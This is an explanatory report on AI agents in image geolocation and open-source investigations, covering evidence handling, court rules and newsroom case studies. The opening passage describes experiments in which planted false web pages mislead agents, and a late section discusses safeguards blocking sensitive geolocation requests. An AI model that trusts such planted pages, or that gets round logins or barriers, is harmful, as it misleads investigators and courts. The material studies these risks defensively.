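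None of these experiments measures the risk to an image investigation. In both Chen and colleagues' tests and Shah and Ozgur's, the agent always received the false page, whereas someone who plants a page on the real web has to get it into the search results first. However, a search about an obscure village or a newly posted video may return so few results that a planted page easily ranks near the top.

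### Human weaknesses and existing defences

People fall for similar tricks. In 2014 newsrooms accepted the staged video of a Syrian boy, and Eklund expected a hurried viewer to miss the fake forest. But in Shah and Ozgur's experiment, people using the same search tool as the models did much better, with accuracy falling only from 98% to 93% when the false article was present. The sample was small, covered only one of the four worlds, and served mainly to show that the questions were answerable. The participants also knew the world was fictional, which may have made them more careful.

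Many newsrooms may use the same model, so an edit that misleads it in one newsroom will probably mislead it in the others, whereas two human reviewers might look at different parts of the picture.

Investigators already have defences against all three kinds of manipulation. They look for earlier copies of the image and for other footage, and treat captions, labels and metadata as claims to test. They also match features that are difficult to fake consistently, such as terrain and the layout of buildings. A shop sign is a good lead but weaker proof, because a forger can change it in minutes. To make the Tigray videos appear to show another real place, a forger would have had to change the gully, the path and the outline of the mountains so that all of them matched that place.

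The defence against misleading maps is to compare maps from different providers and dates. For web pages, it is to trace each claim to its original source and count those sources, rather than the pages that repeat the claim.

An agent could carry out many of these steps, and Shah and Ozgur point out that software can make an agent follow a procedure, while people have to remember to follow one. A program could, for example, mark a location as confirmed only after the agent had opened satellite images from two providers. Under that rule, the agent would have seen an image of the real buildings near St Petersburg. In Seoul, an agent that chose Naver and Google would have satisfied the rule with one image of a fake forest and one that was blurred, and someone would still have had to notice that neither showed the ground.

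## Chain of custody, tool validation and court rules

Requiring an agent to open satellite images from two providers helps in court only if the team can later show which images it opened and that nobody has changed them since. Investigators have to start keeping a record of this when they download an item, because they can rarely reconstruct it afterwards.

Some footage has a record from the moment of filming. Mehandru and Koenig describe eyeWitness to Atrocities, an International Bar Association app that takes the date and location from three different sources and creates a digital fingerprint of the footage. A video on social media usually has no such record, so its chain of custody begins when the investigator downloads it, and the investigator has to work out what happened to it before then.

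### What to record

The Berkeley Protocol includes a one-page form for each collection. It has fields for basic details, such as the web address and the collector's name, and for the start and end times, the name of the package of saved files, a list of their hashes, and a hash of that list. The last part lists the software and the services that supplied the time and other technical details.

Changing any file changes its hash, which changes the list of hashes and therefore the list's own hash. An investigator who gives a lawyer only the list's hash on the day of collection can later show that every file in the package is unchanged.

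OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley also ask investigators to synchronise the computer's clock with a time server, since a slow clock puts the wrong time on every entry. After collection, the log should record all handling of the item, including copying, and what finally happens to it. Anyone who deletes material should record what they deleted, when and why. Because storage decays, the team should periodically recalculate the hashes of randomly chosen files.

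### Why a resized copy has a different hash

SHA-256, a widely used hashing method, turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. For the word "hello" the string begins 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" it begins 185f8db3. Capitalizing one letter changes the whole string because the calculation uses the file's bytes, not their meaning.

Suppose an investigator halves each side of a 2,048 by 1,536 pixel photo before giving it to an agent, which reduces it from about 3.1 million pixels to 0.8 million. The resizing program then compresses the result and may drop the metadata. The two pictures look alike, but their hashes are unrelated. Opening a photo and saving it again as a JPEG usually changes the hash too. Social media platforms also recompress pictures, so the hash of a downloaded photo usually won't match that of the photographer's own file, and the mismatch is not evidence of forgery.

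Only the log connects the resized copy to the original. It must record both hashes, the program's name and version, and the settings. An expert for the other side can then resize the original in the same way and should get the same hash. If the investigator has overwritten the original, nobody can run this check, and a sign that was legible at full size may be lost. The Protocol therefore recommends keeping the untouched original and the working copies on separate storage systems if possible.

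Some AI services also shrink large images after upload, so the model may examine a version that nobody on the team has hashed. Sending a copy already below the service's size limit reduces this problem.

### An example log

The log below is invented. It follows one photo through an agent, with each hash shortened to four characters.

| Time (UTC) | Who or what | Action | Hash | Entry written by |
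|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Capture tool, run by M. Ortiz | Saved the web address, page source, full-page capture and photo | 7c1e (photo) | Software |
| 09:06 | M. Ortiz | Noted why the photo matters, and that the account may not have taken it | – | Person |
| 09:07 | Storage system | Locked the original and made a working copy | 7c1e (both) | Software |
| 09:14 | Image program, version 4.2 | Resized the working copy to 1,024 × 768 | 7c1e to b40a | Software |
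| 09:15 | M. Ortiz | Sent the resized photo and a prompt to the agent | b40a (photo), 19d3 (prompt) | Software |
| 09:15–09:21 | Agent, with exact model version | Made 11 tool calls and opened six pages and two satellite images | e85f (list of hashes) | Software |
| 09:21 | Agent | Returned coordinates and an explanation | 52aa (answer) | Software |
| 10:40 | M. Ortiz | Matched a roofline and a water tank to a satellite image, but found no match for one wall | a6c0 (marked images) | Person |
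| 14:05 | D. Kaya | Repeated the comparison without seeing Ortiz's notes | f317 (notes) | Person |
| 14:30 | Storage system | Recalculated the original's hash | 7c1e (unchanged) | Software |

Software can write seven of the ten entries, probably more reliably than a tired investigator. The other three contain reasons and judgements, including the note about the wall that didn't match. An agent could draft those too, but someone would have to check that they were true.

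Software also records only what passes through it. If Ortiz emails the photo to a friend from a phone, the log will have a gap that nobody can see. The log itself needs protection as well, so it should be in a place where the agent can't edit it. One common method is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

Hₙ = SHA-256(entry n, Hₙ₋₁)

Changing the third entry changes H₃ and every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate all of those hashes, so the team should regularly give the latest one to an outsider.

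### What an agent adds to the record

Under the Protocol, investigators who use automated monitoring tools should always record the tool's name and version and the information they entered. Identifying an agent only as "ChatGPT" or "Gemini" is too vague, since Bellingcat found large differences between products from the same company. The record must include the exact model version, the standing instructions, the settings, every prompt and every file.

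Opposing lawyers can use prompts to attack an expert's evidence, as they did in a lawsuit over a fatal factory explosion in Texas. Koebler's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (2026) puts the value of the lawsuit at $61 million. The plaintiffs' lawyers found that an expert witness for the manufacturer 3M had used ChatGPT, and they claimed that it had produced more than 80% of the expert's report. According to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026), one prompt began "Show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion". An investigator who asks an agent to "confirm that this is Mahibere Dego" is open to the same attack, and the other side will want to see the exact prompt.

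The log should also include each tool call with its result, and the pages as the agent received them, because search results and maps change. The Protocol doesn't require people to record every search result, because that would be too much work. That reason hardly applies to software, and the results an agent ignored may include one that contradicts its answer. But saving everything means storing personal data about strangers. A reasonable compromise might be to keep the addresses of all the results and full copies of only the pages the agent opened.

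Sending the photo to an AI company also puts confidentiality at risk. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley warn that relying on third parties can make it hard to keep an investigation confidential, and that companies may give in to government pressure to hand over private information. The prompt may reveal more than the photo does, because it shows the company what the team suspects. An agent's searches can also reveal those suspicions to search engines and map services. A team can blur witnesses' faces before uploading the photo, but it then has another altered copy to log.

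### Whether the other side can repeat a run

A language model writes in small pieces of text. At each step it gives every possible next piece a score z, and the software usually picks one at random with probability

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

where T is a setting known as the temperature. Suppose the only candidates are "Porto", with a score of 2, and "Braga", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the model writes "Porto" 73% of the time. At 0.2 it does so more than 99% of the time. If it happens to write "Braga" early in a run, the agent may search for different things and end up somewhere else.

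Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always choose the most likely piece of text. Some services don't offer this setting, and answers can vary even with it. Computers round sums, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order can depend on what else the company's servers are processing, and a tiny difference can change which piece is chosen when two are almost equally likely.

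A New York court encountered this variation in *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over a trust. A financial expert had checked some calculations with Microsoft's Copilot but could not remember the prompts. The judge asked Copilot the same question on three court computers and got three different figures, from about $948,000 to $951,000. The court held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that courts should hold a hearing on its reliability before admitting it.

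The difference between those figures was small, but a geolocation agent can name different towns in two runs. If an agent names the same street in 80% of its runs, an opponent who runs it five more times has a 67% chance of getting at least one different answer (1 − 0.8⁵). The investigator could also abuse this variation by rerunning the agent until it gives a convenient answer. If the agent gives a convenient wrong answer in 20% of its runs, an investigator who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of getting that answer at least once. The team should therefore decide beforehand how many runs to make, and disclose every run.

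The other side also needs the same model, but court cases can easily last for years, and a model may be withdrawn before one ends. OpenAI had withdrawn o4-mini-high, the best model in Bellingcat's June 2025 test, by that August. If the model's weights are downloadable, the team can avoid this problem by storing them with their hash and handing over a copy. The team can also run the model on its own computers, which keeps the photo and the prompts in-house. The drawback is lower accuracy, since the downloadable Kimi K3 did worse in Anthropic's test than Anthropic's best models.

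Even if the model is the same, the web will have changed. The team can supply its saved pages for the agent to use in place of live results, but if the new run makes a different search, there will be no saved result for it. Nobody appears to have published a test in which an opposing team tried to repeat an agent's geolocation under these conditions.

Being able to rerun an agent's search exactly may matter less than whether the opposing party can open the satellite image and compare the gully. Human investigators, including Amnesty's, can't repeat their searches exactly either, and nobody expects them to. If the opposing party can check the image, a different answer on a second run is a reason to examine the match more closely, but doesn't refute it. Being unable to repeat the run is a much more serious defect when the agent's answer is the only evidence.

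### Validating an agent before using it

The Protocol's annex on new tools is a list of questions about ownership, security and operation. The table applies the main ones to agents.

| Question in the annex | Agent run by a company | Downloadable model on the team's own computers |
|---|---|---|
| Is the code open? | Usually not | The weights are available, but usually not the training data |
| Who owns and funds it, and how long will it last? | The company can withdraw it | The team can keep a copy |
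| Who stores the data and has access to it? | The company, under its contract and local law | The team, apart from searches sent to outside services |
| Do independent auditors examine it? | Outsiders can test answers but rarely see inside | Outsiders can examine the weights, though they are hard to interpret |
| How often does it change? | Whenever the company decides | When the team decides |

The annex has no question about how often the tool is wrong. The closest one is about its "functionality". This matters little for a program that saves web pages, because an investigator can compare the saved page with the real one, but the error rate is the most important thing to know about a language model.

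BECID's *Protocol for Testing AI and Verification Tools* focuses more on performance. BECID, a Baltic centre that works against disinformation, wrote it for fact-checkers, journalists and researchers who have more verification tools than they can evaluate. It has three phases (preparation, testing and monitoring) and covers usability, bias, work in several languages, EU data protection law and the effect on the organisation. BECID insists that human judgement remain central.

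To apply this to a geolocation agent, a team would first define the task, such as placing street photos from eastern Ukraine within 500 metres, and check whether it may legally upload them. It would then test the agent on unpublished photos from that region that show signs in the local languages. The team should count wrong answers separately from refusals and compare the agent's account of what it did with its log. In the monitoring phase, the team would repeat the test whenever the model changes. BECID wants organisations to share their results openly. For image tests, the team would publish the scores and methods but not the photos.

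It takes fewer test photos to show that an agent is bad than to show that it is good. If an agent makes no errors on n photos, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true error rate is roughly 3/n. A perfect score on 50 photos is therefore compatible with an error rate of about 6%, and a team that wants to claim a rate below 1% needs about 300 photos without a mistake. No current agent comes close to that on mixed photos. An agent might manage it on a narrower set, such as photos where it found the same building in a captioned street panorama, so it would make sense to validate that procedure separately.

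### The International Criminal Court and the EU AI Act

The International Criminal Court has good reason to want digital evidence. Mehandru and Koenig cite a finding by its prosecutor's office that someone may have interfered with witnesses in eight of the court's first nine cases. In the case against Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, the judges found nine of 36 witnesses not credible.

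The court has no special test for AI. Under Article 69(4) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the court, judges may rule on relevance or admissibility by considering how much an item proves and whether it would harm a fair trial. Rule 63 of the court's Rules of Procedure and Evidence lets them assess all evidence freely and bars them from imposing a legal requirement of corroboration. In several trials, judges have admitted most material and left its weight for the final judgment. A gap in an agent's log would therefore probably reduce the weight of a finding more often than it would lead judges to exclude the finding. A conviction requires the evidence as a whole to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and an unsupported location estimate from a model that is usually more than 1 km off would add very little.

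How an agent obtains material can also affect whether a court admits it. Article 69(7) of the Rome Statute excludes evidence obtained by violating the Statute or internationally recognised human rights, if the violation casts substantial doubt on the evidence's reliability or if admitting it would seriously damage the integrity of the proceedings. Mehandru and Koenig don't count illegally obtained information as open-source. A team should therefore prevent its agent from bypassing logins or other barriers, and keep a log that can be used to show it didn't bypass any.

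The EU AI Act regulates the tools used to assess evidence, not the evidence itself. Annex III classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended for use by or on behalf of law enforcement authorities to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations or prosecutions. A police agent that judges whether a video is genuine could easily qualify, while a newsroom's own use normally would not. The requirements for high-risk systems include automatic logging, human oversight and appropriate accuracy. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

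A system that only does preparatory work for a human assessment can fall outside the Act's high-risk category, unless it profiles people, so an agent that only suggests places to check may avoid that category's duties. The Act also generally requires users to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, a minimum that is far too short for a war crimes case.

### US rules on authenticity and reliability

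The US Federal Rules of Evidence set a low standard for authenticity. Rule 901(a) requires only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what the party claims. For the output of a process or system, a party can meet this standard under Rule 901(b)(9) by describing the process or system and showing that it produces an accurate result. Rules 902(13) and 902(14) let a party use a written certificate instead of a live witness. Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic system, and Rule 902(14) covers copies of data authenticated by digital identification, usually a hash. A qualified person could use these two rules to certify much of the example log above.

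A certificate authenticating an agent's output can establish that the agent returned certain coordinates, but not that they are correct. When an expert testifies, Rule 702 requires the party offering the testimony to show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. If the expert relies on an agent, the party has to meet that test for the agent as well.

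The rules have a gap when no expert testifies. According to the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. Bellin makes this point in the abstract of a forthcoming article, reprinted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026).

Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. The first version, quoted in *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), applied the four requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a federal advisory committee of judges and lawyers voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the rule for comment, with the Justice Department against, and the comment period ended in February 2026.

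Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, writes that most commentators thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no problem to solve yet, but others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already offering AI output as evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. In the hearing papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one witness objected to translating a test for human experts "into the world of machines, models and algorithms" and wanted separate standards.

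In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule to cover only artificial intelligence. The new draft ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional cases, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. The draft note suggests questions for judges, and a geolocation agent would struggle with several of them:

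- Has anyone validated it in similar circumstances? The published tests mostly use holiday photos, Flickr pictures and street scenes, so a team working on air strikes would need its own.
- Which records does it keep, and can anyone reproduce or audit the output? A full log allows an audit, but an exact rerun may be impossible.
- Have independent evaluators tested it, and does the other side have access? Outsiders can test most commercial models until the company withdraws them.
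- Can anyone explain how it reached the result? If not, the court should in most cases find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable, although good validation studies could overcome this.

The committee did not send the new draft out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. LCJ, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, wrote *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* for a symposium planned for October 2026 on whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Courts therefore still use the existing rules.

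Bellin proposes instead that courts treat statements by AI as hearsay. Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a report of what someone said outside court, but they make many exceptions for reliable kinds of statement. The committee had thought hearsay rules a poor fit because their usual remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Bellin replies that the existing exceptions are well suited to separating good AI evidence from bad. Under either approach, a party offering an agent's coordinates as evidence would need something better than the agent's answer alone.

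The committee has also drafted a Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, to hold in reserve. Someone who claims that a video is fake would first have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The party offering the video would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. The draft doesn't settle whether a chatbot's opinion that a video looks AI-generated would be enough for the first step. It should not be, because every chatbot in the Tow Center's test called at least one real photo fake. Furman reports that only fifteen judges in a survey had dealt with deepfake issues. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reports that the Canadian province is drafting civil rules on both AI-generated evidence and deepfakes.

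### Leads and proof in court

No court appears to have published a ruling on whether an agent's geolocation can prove where someone filmed a video. *Matter of Weber* concerned a calculation. *State v. Puloka* (Washington State, 2024) is closer because it involved a phone video of a shooting. The defence offered a version that an expert had sharpened with AI software. The judge excluded it, finding the software's methods opaque and not accepted among forensic video analysts. The defendant still had the original video as evidence.

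These decisions come from state trial courts and don't bind other courts, but they fit the distinction between a lead and a verification. How a US federal court would treat an agent's work depends on what the party asks it to prove:

| Use of the agent | What the court has to assess |
|---|---|
| The agent suggests a hillside, and an expert matches it independently | The expert's comparison, under Rule 702 |
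| An expert adopts the agent's answer | The agent's reliability as well, under Rule 702 |
| An officer repeats the agent's answer, with no expert | No rule clearly applies, though the judge can still exclude unfairly prejudicial evidence |
| A party offers the log to show which pages the agent opened | The accuracy of the logging system, under Rules 901 and 902 |

The first use is the safest, because the court can judge the match without deciding whether to trust a language model. The team should still keep the agent's log, because a defence lawyer may ask which other places the agent suggested and why the investigators dropped them. An expert who saw the agent's answer before comparing the pictures may also have been looking for a match. In the example log, Kaya did not see Ortiz's notes but still knew which building to look at. A stronger check would give Kaya several similar buildings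 without saying which one the agent had chosen.

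## Reports from investigations that used language models

In published investigations, people have mostly used language models and related software to find and sort material, and have verified it themselves. The people who built or used the systems usually wrote the accounts, which describe the work well but rarely measure its errors.

### An interview with a fake company

Craig Silverman, a journalist who investigates digital deception, got an interview for a software engineering job despite having no engineering experience. Indicator's *I got inside a North Korean hiring scam* explains that the recruiters didn't mind because they wanted to steal from candidates. They gave candidates a coding exercise with a hidden back door, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets once a candidate began working with the code.

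Silverman used Anthropic's Claude as a research assistant and discussed the method in the Bellingcat talk *Using AI In Investigations* (2026). According to Indicator's *Workshop video using AI to investigate a North Korean hiring scam*, Silverman connected Claude Code, which can work with files and run programs, to the note-taking program Obsidian, the code-hosting site GitHub and a service called OSINT Navigator.

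People could assess the evidence against North Korea without trusting Claude. Silverman spoke to six workers and collected screenshots, code and payment addresses. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Expel, examined material from the investigation and called the operation "almost certainly North Korean". Google's threat analysts found overlaps with a North Korean group they already tracked. TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, analysed two wallets. Indicator published the story with a free package of technical details for security teams.

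Only paying members can read Indicator's detailed breakdown of tools and methods, so readers of the public article can't tell which leads came from Claude or what it got wrong. This matters less here than it would for a geolocation made by an agent alone.

### Choosing which posts to read

Bellingcat's June 2026 guide covers a narrower task, finding reports of civilian harm on the messaging app Telegram. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *How to Use AI to Help Find Civilian Harm*, a summary of the guide, describes a machine learning model that estimates how likely each post from chosen channels is to contain evidence of harm. Investigators start with the highest-scoring posts and do the geolocation and verification themselves. The ranking also spares them some irrelevant graphic material.

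Investigators will notice many of the posts that such a model wrongly ranks high, because they read them, but they have to check the low-ranked posts to find any that it wrongly ranks low. Suppose a team reads the top 500 of 10,000 posts and then a random 300 of the remaining 9,500. If none of the 300 describes civilian harm, probably fewer than 1% of the low-ranked posts do, but that could still mean up to 95 missed reports.

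How a model ranks evidence can also affect an investigation's conclusion. The Online News Association's *Using AI to Analyze Open-Source Intelligence in Ukraine War Reporting* describes a 2023 BBC investigation of a Russian battalion from Vladivostok. Two investigators and a developer had a language model rank tens of thousands of social media posts, then closely read only the top 5–10%. The model ranked posts higher if they mentioned soldiers' relatives, battlefield conditions or equipment, or if they contradicted official reports. The resulting documentary reported a pattern of posts about poor training and equipment that contradicted official statements.

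The posts may well have been accurate, and the team also used facial recognition to follow soldiers from training videos to battlefield footage. But a model told to look for contradictions will rank them first, so the team couldn't tell from the list how common they were. To estimate that, the team would have had to count contradictions in a random sample of all the posts.

### BBC Eye's agents

BBC Eye, which makes investigative documentaries, gave agents more of the work when it investigated Russian nationalist vigilantes. The Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system* describes Haystack, whose agents collect posts, label their text and images, and turn reporters' questions into database queries. The agents gathered 10,000 posts from more than ten groups and made 55,000 assessments of signals such as anti-migrant raids and violence against minorities.

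The agent that delegated tasks did not reliably follow reporters' directions at first, so the team gave it examples of correct behaviour and had it ask about unclear requests. The team also explored letting agents collect, assess and analyse posts from a single prompt, but found they were less likely to guess or go off course when a reporter gave instructions at each stage. Labels such as "definitely" and "probably not" worked less well than "yes", "no" and "not sure".

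Reporters checked the labels and the model's stated reasons while they refined the prompts. Haystack then found hundreds of leads, and team members reviewed the evidence for these leads by hand. Haystack also found slang that the groups used for migrant workers, such as "visiting specialist". Team members who didn't speak Russian confirmed the slang with Russian experts.

With this help, BBC Eye found that Russkaya Obshina, the largest group, appeared to be the most active on the ground. The investigation also drew on financial documents and more than a dozen interviews. Reviewing leads by hand removes false ones, but comparing the groups' raid counts also requires checking the posts that the model labelled "no", since it may have missed some raids. The team gives no error rate for the labels. The posts are also the groups' own publicity, so a group that films more of its raids will seem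 more active.

### A count of the Russian war dead

Important Stories (IStories), a Russian news outlet in exile, spent about a year training a neural network called Charon on hundreds of obituaries that staff had labelled by hand, according to GIJN's *How AI Is Helping Independent Journalists Track Wartime Casualties of Russia*. Charon searches death announcements for soldiers killed in Ukraine and extracts details such as age and region. It leaves a field blank if the detail is missing. Staff then check the entries and fill in the gaps.

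An early version of the software wrongly counted the British actor Alan Rickman among the war dead. Names and dates are still sometimes wrong, and IStories asks readers to report errors. The software found reports faster than people could check them, and by 24 February 2025 IStories had published 103,864 names of people killed or missing, while about 60,000 further reports, some of them duplicates, awaited review.

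Early in Charon's training, about 1 in 100 of the war deaths it identified was missing from the counts of other projects, which collect obituaries by hand. That share later rose to about 30 in 100, which suggests that manual searches had missed many people. Some of the difference may reflect Charon's wider scope, which includes missing soldiers and residents of occupied Ukraine.

### Matching a room to a property

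Cox (2026), in *AI Company Lets Cops Pinpoint Specific Houses*, reports that police have bought Raven, formerly GeoSpy, a tool that suggests the address where someone took a photo. Raven compares a photo of a room with pictures of properties on sites such as Airbnb and Zillow. Unlike a reverse image search, it looks for distinctive features that appear in other pictures of the same place.

Daniel Heinen, chief executive of Graylark Technologies, which makes Raven, says it can geolocate interior photos across "millions of short-term rental units worldwide". In one of the company's videos, Raven traces a picture of a washer and dryer to a rental in Charlotte, North Carolina, within seconds, and a picture of a bathroom to a beach house in Montecito, California.

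Cox found that both results quoted real listings, and that the photos in the Charlotte listing showed the same property. In another video, Raven traced a room to an address in San Francisco and displayed interior photos identical to ones on Zillow. The company chose these examples, so they don't show how often the tool picks the wrong home. The Los Angeles Police Department and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office have both bought access, and emails show that Miami-Dade had a model trained for its own county, but the purchases aren't evidence that the tool helped solve a case.

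Even a low rate of false matches could lead an officer to search a stranger's home if the officer doesn't verify the result. If Raven compared a photo with a million homes and wrongly matched one in 100,000, it would return about ten wrong homes, plus the right one if it was listed. Hotels and apartment blocks often have nearly identical rooms. But Raven displays the listing photos, so an officer can compare the tiles, windows and fittings before acting, and Heinen describes the result as a "location lead" for investigators to verify.

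### Chatbots that misled people about real events

The journalists in these investigations reviewed the software's output before publishing. On X, however, anyone can ask the site's chatbot, Grok, about a picture and share the answer immediately.

In summer 2025, newspapers around the world printed a photo of a girl in Gaza pleading for food. Social media users claimed that it showed refugees in Iraq in 2014, and Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, traced the claim to wrong answers from the chatbot Grok. Atkinson (2025), in *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake by Elon Musk's chatbot*, also traced to Grok the claim that pictures of a malnourished child came from Yemen in 2016. An Associated Press photographer had taken them in Gaza in July 2025. Grok also said that an AFP photo of a starving child in Gaza was from Yemen in 2016. Internet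 users then accused the French newspaper *Libération*, which had published the photo, of manipulation, according to Arab News' *Grok, is that Gaza?*.

Grok made similar mistakes about breaking news. After the Bondi Beach shooting in Australia, it described a verified clip of a confrontation with an attacker as an old video of a man climbing a palm tree. It said another scene was from a cyclone and corrected that answer only when a user pressed it, according to The Standard's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting*. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that Grok repeated the false location from a video's caption and insisted that a real photo of the fire was AI-generated.

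Two people who ask a language model about the same event may get different answers. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts on X and found inaccurate and conflicting verifications. In the same month, DW reported contradictory answers about a photo of troops sent to protests in Los Angeles.

In these cases, the errors reached the public and damaged trust in genuine photos. The cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, because fact-checkers look for false claims. Grok may appear so often partly because it answers in public. If another chatbot makes the same mistake in a private conversation, fact-checkers may never see it.

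### Errors by trained people

Newsrooms also get images wrong. In *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets*, Baig and Kietzmann (2026) acknowledge that AI-generated pictures fooled their own employer, DW. Three agencies had supplied *Der Spiegel* with images from an Iranian source, and a fourth, ANP, had passed images from the same source to the broadcaster RTL. DW reports that many agencies have since blocked that source or taken other steps.

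Checking the place and the event may not be enough to expose a fake. The Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT's core assumptions* describes how major newsrooms validated Israel's video of its strike on Evin Prison in Tehran, even though the footage of this real event was fabricated.

Experts can also disagree after careful work. Columbia Journalism Review's *The future of visual investigations if we can't trust our eyes* describes how several newsrooms and independent groups investigated the same event. Some contradicted each other, and several published inaccurate or inconclusive findings, followed by amendments and editors' notes.

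An agent should therefore be compared with a team that makes mistakes and corrects some of them, but these cases don't show how often such teams are wrong, because nobody counted the images that the same newsrooms handled correctly. Controlled tests do give human error rates. In AnachroBench, for example, participants accepted 11% of altered historical photos, but they worked without the colleagues, sources and other footage available in an investigation.

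### How investigators divide the work

Willison quotes Eliot Higgins's comparison of AI to an electric whisk, which implies that people still do the checking. The Association of British Investigators similarly says that most practitioners use AI for contained tasks, such as summarising documents and organising notes, and check the output rigorously.

An article in Open Canada argues that adopting AI quickly is vital because the amount of material, much of it now AI-generated, is outgrowing what people can handle. The article also reports that when one investigator asked Gemini to research the investigator's own background, it found pages about open-source work and an earlier acting career but wrongly concluded that they belonged to two different people in Toronto with the same name.

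Nico Dekens is more worried about how AI affects the people doing the checking. In *The slow collapse of critical thinking in OSINT due to AI*, Dekens (2026) describes analysts who start by asking for summaries and translations, then let the model draft reports and generate leads, and end up "verifying less, questioning less, relying more". Dekens uses AI daily and is reporting personal observations, not a measured decline. *OSINT State of Play*, by OSINT Combine, a company in the field, is more enthusiastic and calls AI a "force multiplier", but it also warns of cognitive decline.

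If Dekens is right, requiring a person to approve every answer will give less protection as the answers improve, because people will find fewer mistakes and look less carefully. A newsroom could test this by adding known errors to the agent's output and counting how many its reviewers catch. Tal Hagin, an open-source analyst interviewed by PolitiFact (2026), says reviewers should open the sources a chatbot cites and never rely only on its summary.

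In *Memorializing IHL violations in the age of AI*, Forgione and Mahadinah (2026) write that AI can help cross-check scattered records and reduce researchers' exposure to traumatic accounts, but can't replace the access to places and survivors that human rights work also requires. They add that victims could face retaliation if their accounts reach third parties without their consent.

### When safeguards block an investigator

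A researcher looking for the house where soldiers held a prisoner may send a model a photo of a room and ask about the address, and a stalker may do the same. Safeguards that block the stalker could also block the researcher, because the model has no reliable way to tell them apart.

These reports give little evidence of how often models refuse investigators' requests. The accounts of Haystack and Charon mention no blocked requests, and the refusals in Bellingcat's October test concerned photos that were unsuitable or contained too little information. Those photos were probably less sensitive than a picture of a private bedroom or a wounded prisoner. Testers could measure the problem by sending sensitive images to several models, with and without an explanation of the investigation, and counting refusals separately from wrong answers. After a refusal, investigators at least know that they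 need another method. One option may be to run a model with downloadable weights on their own computers, though such a model can have safeguards too.

### Unpublished failures and missing comparisons

Published cases probably overstate how well the tools work, because a team that tries an agent and gives up has little reason to write about it, and finished stories seldom mention failed leads. The Vladivostok investigation, for example, had already won an award for AI innovation when the Online News Association chose it for a series on newsroom uses of AI.

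Most reports also lack a comparison with work done without AI. BBC Eye estimates that reading the posts by hand would have taken weeks or months, but no second team did this. Such a team might have read fewer posts and found the same story, or missed it. A fair trial would give two similar teams the same posts and deadline, let only one use the agent, and have outsiders count the true leads each team found, the false leads it accepted and the hours it spent checking.
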